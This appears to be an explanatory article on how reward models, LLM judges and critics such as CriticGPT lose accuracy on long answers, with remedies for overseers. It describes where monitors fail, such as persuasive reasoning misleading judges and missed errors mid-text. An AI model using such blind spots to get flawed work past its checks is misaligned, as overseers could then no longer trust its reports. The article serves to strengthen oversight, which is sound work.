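A reward model scores answers, often to supply the training signal for another model. *Long-form RewardBench* compares two kinds, scoring models and generative judges. A scoring model is a language model with an extra final layer that turns its hidden state into a single number. A generative judge produces its verdict as text, either a score for one answer or a choice between several. Unlike a scoring model, it can generate written reasoning before the verdict.

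In most of the benchmark's tasks, the reward model has to pick a good answer over three worse ones. The good answers average about 3,200 tokens. The best of the scoring models has only 3 billion parameters but scored 74.9%, about the same as GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4%). Generative judges did better in maths, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90% and most scoring models scored about 70%.

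Generative judges did much worse when they marked each answer separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. This happened because judges often gave a good answer and a bad one the same mark, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. A tie also provides no training signal in favour of the better answer.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were better for everything except maths. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that this is circular, because a judge can score well by sharing those models' biases.

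### A needle test with planted errors

The benchmark's needle test avoids the circularity because the researchers planted the errors, so they knew which answer was worse. They took 100 requests, leaving out maths problems because an inserted error would disrupt the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 answered each request at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two copies of each answer, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase into one and a similar but true or harmless one at the same place in the other. The reward model had to prefer the copy with the true or harmless insertion.

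The harmless insertion controls for the interruption that any added sentence can cause, since a model might mark an answer down just because it reads badly. Both copies contain an inserted sentence, and only its content differs.

The researchers tested one model of each kind on 7,200 pairs. The generative judge, GPT-4o, was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally became less accurate on longer ones. It did better on errors near the start or end than in the middle. The accuracy of the scoring model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, varied less with length but was highest for errors near the end.

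The paper suggests that the scoring model learned this preference in training. Each pair of texts it trained on began with the same request and differed only later, so the later part mattered more. Another possible cause is that scoring models usually calculate the score from the last token, and position encodings favour nearby tokens. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The test covered only one scoring model and one generative judge, both from 2024, so the differences between them may not hold for other models of either kind. The paper shows the results as heat maps without average scores, so the size of the decline is unclear. GPT-4o also wrote the false statements, which could have made them easier or harder for it to recognise. In the benchmark's main results, generative judges read all the competing answers together, while scoring models read one at a time. If the needle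 test worked the same way, GPT-4o read twice as much text at once as the scoring model.

Longer answers may also have contained more errors, which further complicates the results. The paper describes inserting one error per 1,000 tokens, which would put one error in the shortest answers and eight in the longest. A judge that detected each error 30% of the time would detect at least one of eight 94% of the time. GPT-4o's decline would then understate how much harder a single error became to find. An answer with errors throughout would also have no single error position.

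Each pair may instead contain a single error, with longer answers supplying more pairs. This would explain the total number of pairs, because the numbers from 1 to 8 add up to 36, and 100 requests with 36 insertions each and two types of error make exactly 7,200. The number of errors per answer would then be constant and couldn't distort the effect of length.

A separate experiment tested whether reward models need long training examples. The researchers divided 30,000 pairs of answers into four groups by length and trained scoring models and generative judges on each group. The scoring models did about equally well whichever group they trained on, while the generative judges tended to do better after training on longer answers.

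### Long sources and long reports

The material an answer refers to can also be long. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four generative judges a document, a question and two answers, and asked which answer was better. With documents under 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and one was almost always right. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

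On one set of reasoning tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% at 128,000 tokens, where random guessing would score 50%. Poor judgement alone can't explain scores so far below chance. Tang and colleagues found that judges often ignored the required answer format when the input was long, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Training on long inputs raised a small Qwen model's score on the full benchmark from 31.3 to 43.9, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5 for random guessing.

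Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on reports, surveys, stories and other outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The best combination of judge and instructions agreed with the experts 67% of the time, and the average was 56%.

They also sorted the outputs in each of six datasets into four groups by length and tested four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys and for long chains of reasoning. On another set of research reports, all four judges were most accurate on the second-shortest group. Longer stories were no harder to judge than shorter ones, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern. The outputs differed in more than length, so length may not have caused the declines.

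A model can also give a high score to a long answer that doesn't answer the question. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### CriticGPT

An overseer can't tell from a low score what is wrong with an answer. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to explain the problems in code written by ChatGPT. It quotes suspicious passages and comments on each one.

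In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on such rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

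To produce a final critique, the system generated 28 candidates and added a bonus to each candidate's reward score for every passage it quoted. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more bugs but contained more false claims.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims.

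CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave answers that had been rated flawless a much lower rating 6% of the time. The answers CriticGPT flagged thus seem about four times as likely to have a serious problem, although some contractors may have agreed because the critique persuaded them.

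McAleese and colleagues note that the code in their tests was usually quite short and never spanned several files. They also didn't study bugs spread over many lines. Their results therefore don't show how well CriticGPT would do on long answers or on errors that span several passages.

The tests also can't show what it means when CriticGPT finds nothing. All the code in the two main test sets contained a known bug, so the tests didn't measure how often CriticGPT raises false alarms on correct code. The search method forced the critic to quote at least one passage, so it never reported finding no problems.

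### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

OpenAI's later reviewer, part of its Codex coding system, can open other files in a project and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex writes by itself. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. For the checks it uses in training, OpenAI prefers to catch as many errors as possible. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

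In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 code changes. When given only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code. These results may differ from OpenAI's because Kumar chose the extra code in advance, while OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. The study used 1,000 changes to public software projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later found. Reviewers could explore the project but didn't know that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older.

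Bugs in larger changes still had a lower chance of detection when the researchers controlled for other features, such as the severity of the bug and whether it was visible in the changed lines. An increase of one standard deviation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of detection by 0.59, which would lower a 72% chance to about 60%. The size of the whole project had no detectable effect. The amount of code to check therefore seems to matter more than the amount available to read, although an unmeasured difference between large and small changes could explain part of the result.

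The reviewers also did worse on private code than on public code. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two large private collections, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Yang and colleagues also found cases in which a reviewer was misled by a description of the change or a comment in the code.

### Reasoning that persuades the judge

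Long answers often include an argument for their own conclusions. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how such arguments affect LLM judges. Models answered factual questions, and judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. A judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

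The table gives results for 500 questions, with "uncertain" counted as a flag. Each cell shows the rate without the reasoning, then with it. Qwen3-8B answered 23% of its questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.1 46%.

| Answers written by | Judge | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% |
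| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 77% → 9% | 26% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83% → 13% | 6% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82% → 6% | 22% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% |

Qwen's reasoning misled the weakest judge but made Claude and DeepSeek more likely to mark answers wrong. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong. But it also began to mark many correct answers wrong, so its informedness fell from 0.62 to 0.48.

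DeepSeek's reasoning misled every judge in the table. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so a judge that works out its own answer might be harder to mislead.

Another experiment inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start or end of the reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 49% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39% with the statements at the end and 18% with them at the start. Other judges also reacted more strongly to statements at the start, though for some the difference was small. This is the reverse of the scoring model's preference for late material in the needle test. The statements had no bearing on whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how irrelevant text sways a judge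 rather than how the position of an error affects its detection.

The results show only that a judge can do worse when it has more to read. The experiment didn't vary the length of the reasoning, so it didn't test whether longer arguments are more persuasive.

### People checking answers of different lengths

People who review a model's answers can also accept a wrong conclusion. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had made the conclusion wrong in seven of the answers and left the reasoning intact.

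| Length of answer | Wrong answers recognised (95% interval) | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers give readers enough detail without overwhelming them. The evidence is weak, because there were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per group, and some may have been harder to recognise than others. Even the longest answers had only 150 words, so the study can't show how people would do on answers of several thousand tokens.

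The low recognition rates matter more than the differences between lengths. With short answers, people rejected 25% of the wrong ones and 28% of the correct ones, which is no better than chance. An overseer therefore can't assume that a quick human check will catch what a critic misses.

### What a critic's silence is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and a critic falsely flags 10% of the 800 error-free ones. The critic passes the other 720 error-free answers, along with any answers whose errors it misses. The number it misses depends on its recall.

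| Recall | Flawed answers passed | Sound answers passed | Chance of an error when the critic is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| 70% | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 720 | 12.2% |
| 30% | 140 | 720 | 16.3% |
| 10% | 180 | 720 | 20.0% |

For an error rate p, recall r and false alarm rate f, the general formula is

chance of an error after silence = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

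With a recall of 10%, the critic flags flawed and sound answers equally often, so its silence leaves the risk at the original 20%.

The same calculation shows that persuasive reasoning can make a grader's approval almost useless to an overseer. If 20% of answers were wrong, a DeepSeek answer that GPT-4o accepted would have a 4% chance of being wrong if GPT-4o had seen only the answer, and an 18% chance if it had also seen the reasoning.

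An overseer who measures a model's recall as 90% on short answers will estimate a 2.7% chance that an answer the model doesn't flag contains an error. If the model's recall on long answers is only 50%, the chance for those answers is 12.2%.

Using the number of flags to estimate how many answers contain errors can make this mistake worse. With a recall of 90%, the critic would flag 26% of all answers, but with a recall of 50% it flags only 18%. An overseer who still assumes 90% would mistake the drop in flags for an improvement in the work, and conclude that only 10% of the long answers contain errors, half the true share. The overseer would then estimate a 1.2% chance that an unflagged answer contains an error, when the real chance is about 12%.

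Long answers also have more places for errors. Suppose each 1,000-token part of an answer has a 20% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, and the critic checks each part with the same recall and false alarm rate as before. If the critic reports no errors in an eight-part answer, the chance that the answer contains at least one is 20% when recall is 90% and 65% when recall is 50%.

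How a critic's recall varies with position affects where the remaining risk lies. Suppose an answer has at most one error, equally likely to be in either half, and the critic catches 90% of errors in the first half but only 10% in the second. Its average recall is 50%, so when it reports no error, the chance that the answer contains one is the same 12.2%, but the second half accounts for 11 of those percentage points. An overseer with time to read only half the answer should read the second half.

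A critic that flags more errors isn't necessarily more accurate. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that models reviewing more planned actions at once rejected more often without getting better at separating good actions from bad ones. Suppose 20% of answers contain an error and a critic flags 90% of those. If its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 40%, the chance that an unflagged answer contains an error would rise from 2.7% to 4%, and the overseer would have many more false reports to check.

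To estimate the risk for long answers, an overseer needs to test the critic on answers of that length, some with errors planted at different positions and some with none. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the critic finds 25 of 50 planted errors, its true recall could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. With the same error and false alarm rates as before, the chance that an answer contains an error when the critic flags nothing would then be between 9% and 15%, at least three times the estimate from the test on short answers.

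## Splitting the text, repeating the review and other remedies

An overseer can raise a critic's recall on a long text by splitting the text, directing the critic to one part, listing the claims, letting the critic search, or repeating the review. Most of these remedies also produce more false alarms, and each works better for some errors than for others.

### Cutting the text into chunks

The simplest remedy is to have software split the text into chunks and send each one to the critic in a separate request. The critic then has less text to attend to at once, and if it tends to stop after a few findings, it can report a few per chunk. Both effects could have contributed to the higher recall that Sovrano and colleagues found when models reviewed code in chunks.

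False alarms add up across chunks. If a critic wrongly flags 2% of error-free chunks, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in an error-free report of 50 chunks is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Even at 0.5% per chunk, the chance would be 22%.

Chunks also separate passages that the critic needs to compare. If a text has m claims and software cuts it into k equal chunks, the share of claim pairs within a single chunk is

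(m/k − 1) / (m − 1), or about 1/k.

When a text with 2,000 claims is split into 50 chunks, only about 2% of the pairs of claims fall in the same chunk. Contradictory passages may be closer together than random pairs, so splitting could separate fewer of them in practice. But the railway's two dates for the tunnel, 157 pages apart, would never appear in the same request.

Overlapping chunks help with errors near a boundary. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), which deals with legal documents, makes an extra chunk from the end of each chunk and the start of the next. If each extra chunk takes half of each neighbour, 50 chunks become 99 and the critic reads almost twice as much text, but the share of pairs of passages that appear in the same chunk rises only from 2% to 3%.

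Smaller overlaps require less extra processing. In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026), overlaps of about 10% and 20% increased the amount of text to process by 10% to 26%. They didn't help a search system find more of the relevant evidence, and in English it found 3 to 4 percentage points less, possibly because duplicated text took up space in the results. A critic that reads every chunk wouldn't have this problem, although it might report the same error twice.

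### Directing the critic to one part

Focus-sentence prompting preserves context by keeping the whole text in every request, but this becomes expensive for long texts. A 300-page report has about 180,000 tokens and perhaps 6,750 sentences, so one request per sentence would take about 1.2 billion input tokens.

OpenAIReview, the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested on research papers, sends much less. Each request contains only one passage, its neighbours and a running summary, so the critic can't compare a passage with an earlier figure that the summary left out. The critic's instructions are to check whether the surrounding text resolves a concern before reporting it, but users still complained about false positives.

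How a request describes the task can matter even when the text under review stays the same. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) had a critic review scientific programs that each carried out one step of a larger problem. In one version, the request began with the whole problem. In the other, it named the step to check and gave the whole problem at the end as background.

Naming the step cut the critic's false alarms over eight readings from 68.7% to 36.0% of correct programs. Recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%, but informedness rose from 0.19 to 0.37. In the first version, the critic had flagged some correct programs on the grounds that one step didn't solve the whole problem.

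### Listing the claims and checking the list

Claim extraction groups related claims from distant passages. A model reads each chunk and lists its factual claims, with the subject, the value and the page number. Software or another model groups the claims by subject, and the critic looks for conflicts within each group. If the grouping works, the tunnel's two reopening dates appear on neighbouring lines.

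*SLIDERS* (2026), a system for combining evidence from many documents, stores the information it extracts in a database, where a coding agent reconciles it, so the information doesn't all have to fit into a context window. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a way to check a document against itself by finding evidence about each claim elsewhere in the document and labeling that evidence as supporting, contradicting or neutral.

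Dong tested a strict version of this idea on reports of scientific results. Each number had to come with its source file and the quoted passage it was taken from, so that ordinary software could compare them. The software flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results file or run log. Because it can only find disagreements, it flagged none of the 25 reports in which the report, results file and run log all contained the same wrong result, while a model flagged 23 of them. This kind of comparison doesn't get less reliable as the report gets longer.

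Extraction can also lose errors. If it has an independent 90% chance of capturing each claim, both sides of a contradiction reach the list only 81% of the time. Grouping can fail when pages use different names for the same subject, as in the tunnel example. If the list leaves out a detail such as "for freight trains", two compatible claims can look contradictory.

A result from question answering suggests that compressing text can greatly reduce accuracy. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that replacing a method that summarised documents before reasoning about them raised answer accuracy from 49.7% to 86.4%. The new method may also have differed in other ways. Still, a critic should reopen the original pages before it reports a conflict from a list.

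### Letting the critic search the text

An overseer can also store the text in files and let the critic open the parts it needs. In *You don't need long context* (2026), a model answers questions this way with ordinary search commands. It decides which names, quantities or claims matter, searches for them and their synonyms, and reads a few lines around each match. In a review, the critic can go through a list of the report's claims and search the rest of the report for the subject of each one, much as the CLAIRE system does for Wikipedia.

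In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write programs that examine a stored text and call the model again on parts of it. With GPT-5, this method beat compaction (shortening earlier material to make room) by a median of 26% on long-context tasks, at a comparable cost. The tasks didn't involve looking for errors. In a review, such a program could loop through every page, so the critic wouldn't have to choose in advance which pages to check.

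A critic that chooses what to read can skip the passage with the error. *Antaeus* (2026) tested this with logic vulnerabilities in whole code projects. Agents that explored freely inspected only some of the functions, and on average they found a confirmed vulnerability in fewer than 60% of repeated runs. The paper's system, which analyses every function under consideration, found such a vulnerability in more than 85% of runs. It recovered 20 of 35 vulnerabilities but raised more false alarms than the agents, which the paper attributes to the amount of code it covers. When an agent reports no errors, an overseer should therefore check its log to see which pages it opened.

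Tools don't help every model. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested proofreading agents on Chinese paragraphs averaging 466 characters. The agents wrote a to-do list of places to check, searched for evidence, and used a tool to confirm that each correction matched exactly one place in the text. The table compares their F1 for detecting errors with that of two simpler methods.

| Model | Single prompt | One search, then correction | Agent |
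|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.9 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.5 | 67.9 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.2 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

Kai and colleagues included the to-do list partly to keep the agent from overlooking the middle of long inputs, but these paragraphs are too short to show whether the list does so.

Recursion can also trace a known error to its origin. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method for reports written by several agents. The method checks whether an agent's output follows from its inputs and cites them correctly. If it does, the method repeats the check on the agent that supplied the relevant input.

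### Reading the same text several times

If a critic finds a share r of the errors in one pass, and each pass misses errors independently of the others, k passes together miss a share of (1 − r)^k. If each pass finds 30% of the errors, four passes together would miss 24%.

This rule fails when all the passes share a position bias. Suppose the critic finds 60% of the errors in the first half of a report and none in the second half, with equally many errors in each. Its recall is still 30%, but four passes find only 49% of the errors, and no number of passes can find more than half.

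Dong had a critic based on GPT-5.6 review 110 defective programs eight times each. A single review detected 10.7% of them, and the eight reviews together detected 30.0%. If the reviews had been independent, they would have detected about 60%. The eight reviews together also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

These programs are short functions, so position is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall. In 57 cases, all three groups of critics missed the defect on every reading. Two models that rated these cases agreed that in 44 of them the specification didn't settle what the program should do. Rereading can't help when the text lacks the information needed to recognise an error.

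Better instructions can improve detection without more passes. When Dong added one sentence telling the critic to look for behaviour that the visible tests don't cover, the number of defective programs flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The added sentence may also have increased false alarms, but that result was uncertain.

An overseer also has to decide how to combine the passes. The table assumes independent passes, each with a recall of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

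| Rule for reporting an error | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30% | 10% |
| Any of three passes | 66% | 27% |
| At least two of three passes | 22% | 3% |
| At least two of eight passes | 74% | 19% |

A majority vote lowers recall when each pass is more likely to miss an error than to find it. When recall is above 50% and the false alarm rate is below 50%, voting should improve both. Tan and colleagues found this with GPT-4o. Its recall on documents with contradictions rose from 76% to 79%, and its false alarm rate fell from 40% to 30%. But with an open Llama model, recall barely changed and the false alarm rate rose from 25% to 34%. The repeated answers were sampled more randomly than the single answer, which may explain this.

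*SWR-Bench* (2025) used an additional request to merge up to ten reviews of the same code change. This improved recall more than precision, and separate reviews of the same change often disagreed.

Redact-and-retry removes errors that the critic has already reported, which can make later passes less repetitive. It raised the share of contradictory documents in which GPT-4o identified the altered sentence from 54% to 63%, but required about three more requests. A final filter reduced the sentences reported per document from 6.4 to 2.3, but also lowered the share to 57%. The false alarm rate stayed at 40% because the method keeps the critic's first verdict on whether the document has a contradiction.

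### Fresh sessions and further rounds

When a model reviews its own work in the session where it wrote it, the whole conversation is still in its input. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether starting a new session helps, using 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each.

In this March 2026 study, a review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which isn't significantly lower than the fresh review's score. The first version of the paper had reported that the fresh review also beat the single review, but this advantage disappeared when Song averaged all the runs and excluded one whose records couldn't be verified. A fresh session therefore seems to help with repeated reviews, but there is little evidence that it improves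 the first one.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same material to test whether a second round of review adds anything. The critic, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed each work once or twice. In some conditions, the second review also included questions about the work, with or without answers from another session that played the author.

| Condition | Recall | Precision | F1 | False reports per work |
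|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 52.9% | 29.7% | 37.6% | 5.2 |
| Second review with questions | 59.1% | 19.7% | 29.3% | 9.2 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 60.7% | 20.4% | 30.3% | 8.5 |
| Second review from scratch | 62.0% | 16.8% | 26.3% | 9.7 |

The single review scored higher here than in the earlier paper because Song changed how software matched reports to planted errors. With questions and answers, the second round added 0.37 detected errors and 3.24 false reports per work. In a pilot, some second reviews criticised the author's answers instead of the work, and clearer instructions only partly solved this.

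Song concludes that one round is best. That is true by F1, but an overseer who worries more about missed errors might accept more false reports for higher recall. The scoring also counted repeated reports of the same error against precision. Without that penalty, average precision would be about 34% for one review and 24% for two reviews from scratch, a smaller but still substantial gap. A majority vote over three separate reviews had the highest F1, 39.3%, only slightly better than one review.

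### Using different models

Different models may miss different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that two fresh reviews by Claude together caught 42.7% of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger critic.

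Even the mixed pair wasn't independent. Claude found 37% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%, so independent reviews would have caught 64% together.

Nguyen and colleagues tested six models with OpenAIReview. Together, the models found 83.3% of the errors planted in research papers, compared with 71.6% for the best model alone. Anyone combining all six would also have to sort through the false reports from each. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of critics for hardware designs, also recommends combining different models over running one repeatedly.

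Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily improve the work. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a model wrote programs and revised them after a review. The programs passed their tests in 77% of cases with one reviewer and 75% with two independent reviewers. The pass rate depends on repair as well as detection, so the second reviewer may have found errors that the model then failed to fix.

### Changing the order of the text

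Reordering the text between passes could counteract a position bias by putting each part in a favourable position once. Suppose a critic finds 90% of errors in the first half of its input and 10% in the second. Two independent passes in the same order find 59% of all errors. If the halves swap places for the second pass, every error has a 90% chance of being found in one pass and a 10% chance in the other, so the two passes together find 91%.

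There is little direct evidence on these remedies. *Hearing the Order* (2025) cites studies in which averaging a model's answers over different orders of multiple-choice options consistently reduced position bias. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found that the first piece of evidence still had the most influence after shuffling. For example, it accounted for 59% of the total influence on Llama 3.1 8B when the evidence was ambiguous.

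These findings are compatible because a single shuffle leaves the bias in place and only changes which passage benefits. So an overseer needs to review the passages in several orders and combine the results.

The coding company Cursor used this approach in its code reviewer, Bugbot. According to a passage quoted in *Bug bot efficiency*, an early version ran eight passes with the code changes in random order, discarded bugs only one pass had found, and sent the rest to another model for checking. *Building a better Bugbot*, a summary of the company's account, calls the combination of shuffling and voting surprisingly effective. Because Bugbot used both, its success doesn't show how much the shuffling contributed. Comparing eight shuffled passes with eight passes in the original order would show that.

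Not every text can be reordered safely. Independent code changes are easy to shuffle, but moving a chapter ahead of the definitions it uses can make correct passages look wrong.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning lets a model write down the values it is comparing before it reaches a verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, asking for the reasoning before the verdict produced the largest improvement.

He and colleagues tested two open models on English financial documents, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the recall of the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 25% to 38% and its precision from 14% to 39%. For Qwen3-14B, recall rose only from 38% to 42%, while precision rose from 17% to 47%. Reasoning mainly reduced the larger model's false reports. The percentages imply a total of 150 errors, of which the larger model found only six more with reasoning.

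More reasoning isn't always better. In Ahuja and colleagues' plot-hole test, o3-mini did worse at high reasoning effort than at low. Reasoning also uses output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens.

### Training on long inputs

Training can address both weak attention over long distances and the tendency to write short answers. Domhan and Zhu found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on translations of different lengths made it list a similar number of errors at every length.

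*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models can detect false statements in summaries of long novels. Performance tended to fall with length, and at 64,000 and 100,000 tokens some models repeated themselves or wrote a new summary instead of checking the one provided. Open models fine-tuned for long inputs did better. At the greatest lengths, having several models decide together gave no clear advantage over using one strong model.

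Longer training examples don't help every model, as *Long-form RewardBench* showed with scoring models. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model and many texts with known errors, which most overseers don't have.

### A plan for a 300-page report

An overseer could combine these remedies for a 300-page report of 180,000 tokens. Software would first cut the report into 60 five-page chunks of 3,000 tokens each.

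1. A model lists the factual claims in each chunk with their page numbers. At 50 claims per chunk and 25 tokens per claim, the list has 3,000 claims and 75,000 tokens.
2. A model reads the list and matches different names for the same subject, such as the tunnel and Carr Hill.
3. Two different models review every chunk for local errors. Each request also includes half a page from either side and a page or two of key definitions and figures from the list.
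4. A critic compares the claims about each subject, with about 100 claims per request. Ordinary software checks sums and looks for numbers that should match.
5. A critic rechecks each reported error in a fresh session, with up to four pages of the original text.

The table gives the approximate cost if the critics report 150 possible errors.

| Step | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
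| List the claims | 60 | 210,000 | 75,000 |
| Match the names | 1 | 75,000 | 10,000 |
| Review the chunks with two models | 120 | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Compare the claims | 30 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Recheck the reports | 150 | 450,000 | 75,000 |
| Total | 361 | 1,425,000 | 310,000 |

The input is about eight times that of a single reading of the report, and long reasoning could multiply the output. The final step is worth including because false alarms also accumulate across local reviews. With a 2% false alarm rate per request, 120 local reviews of an error-free report would have a 91% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

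The plan would still miss many contradictions. To find one, the model must extract the first claim, extract the second, group them together, notice the conflict and confirm it. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of success, the model finds 59% of the contradictions. The name-matching step may be the weakest because it is also a long-input task. Detecting missing content would still require a separate checklist.

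No published study has tested this exact combination. An overseer could try it on a copy of the report with 20 planted local errors and 20 planted contradictions spread throughout. If most of the contradictory claims never reach the claim list, smaller chunks might help. If they reach the list but are put in different groups, the overseer should improve the name matching instead.
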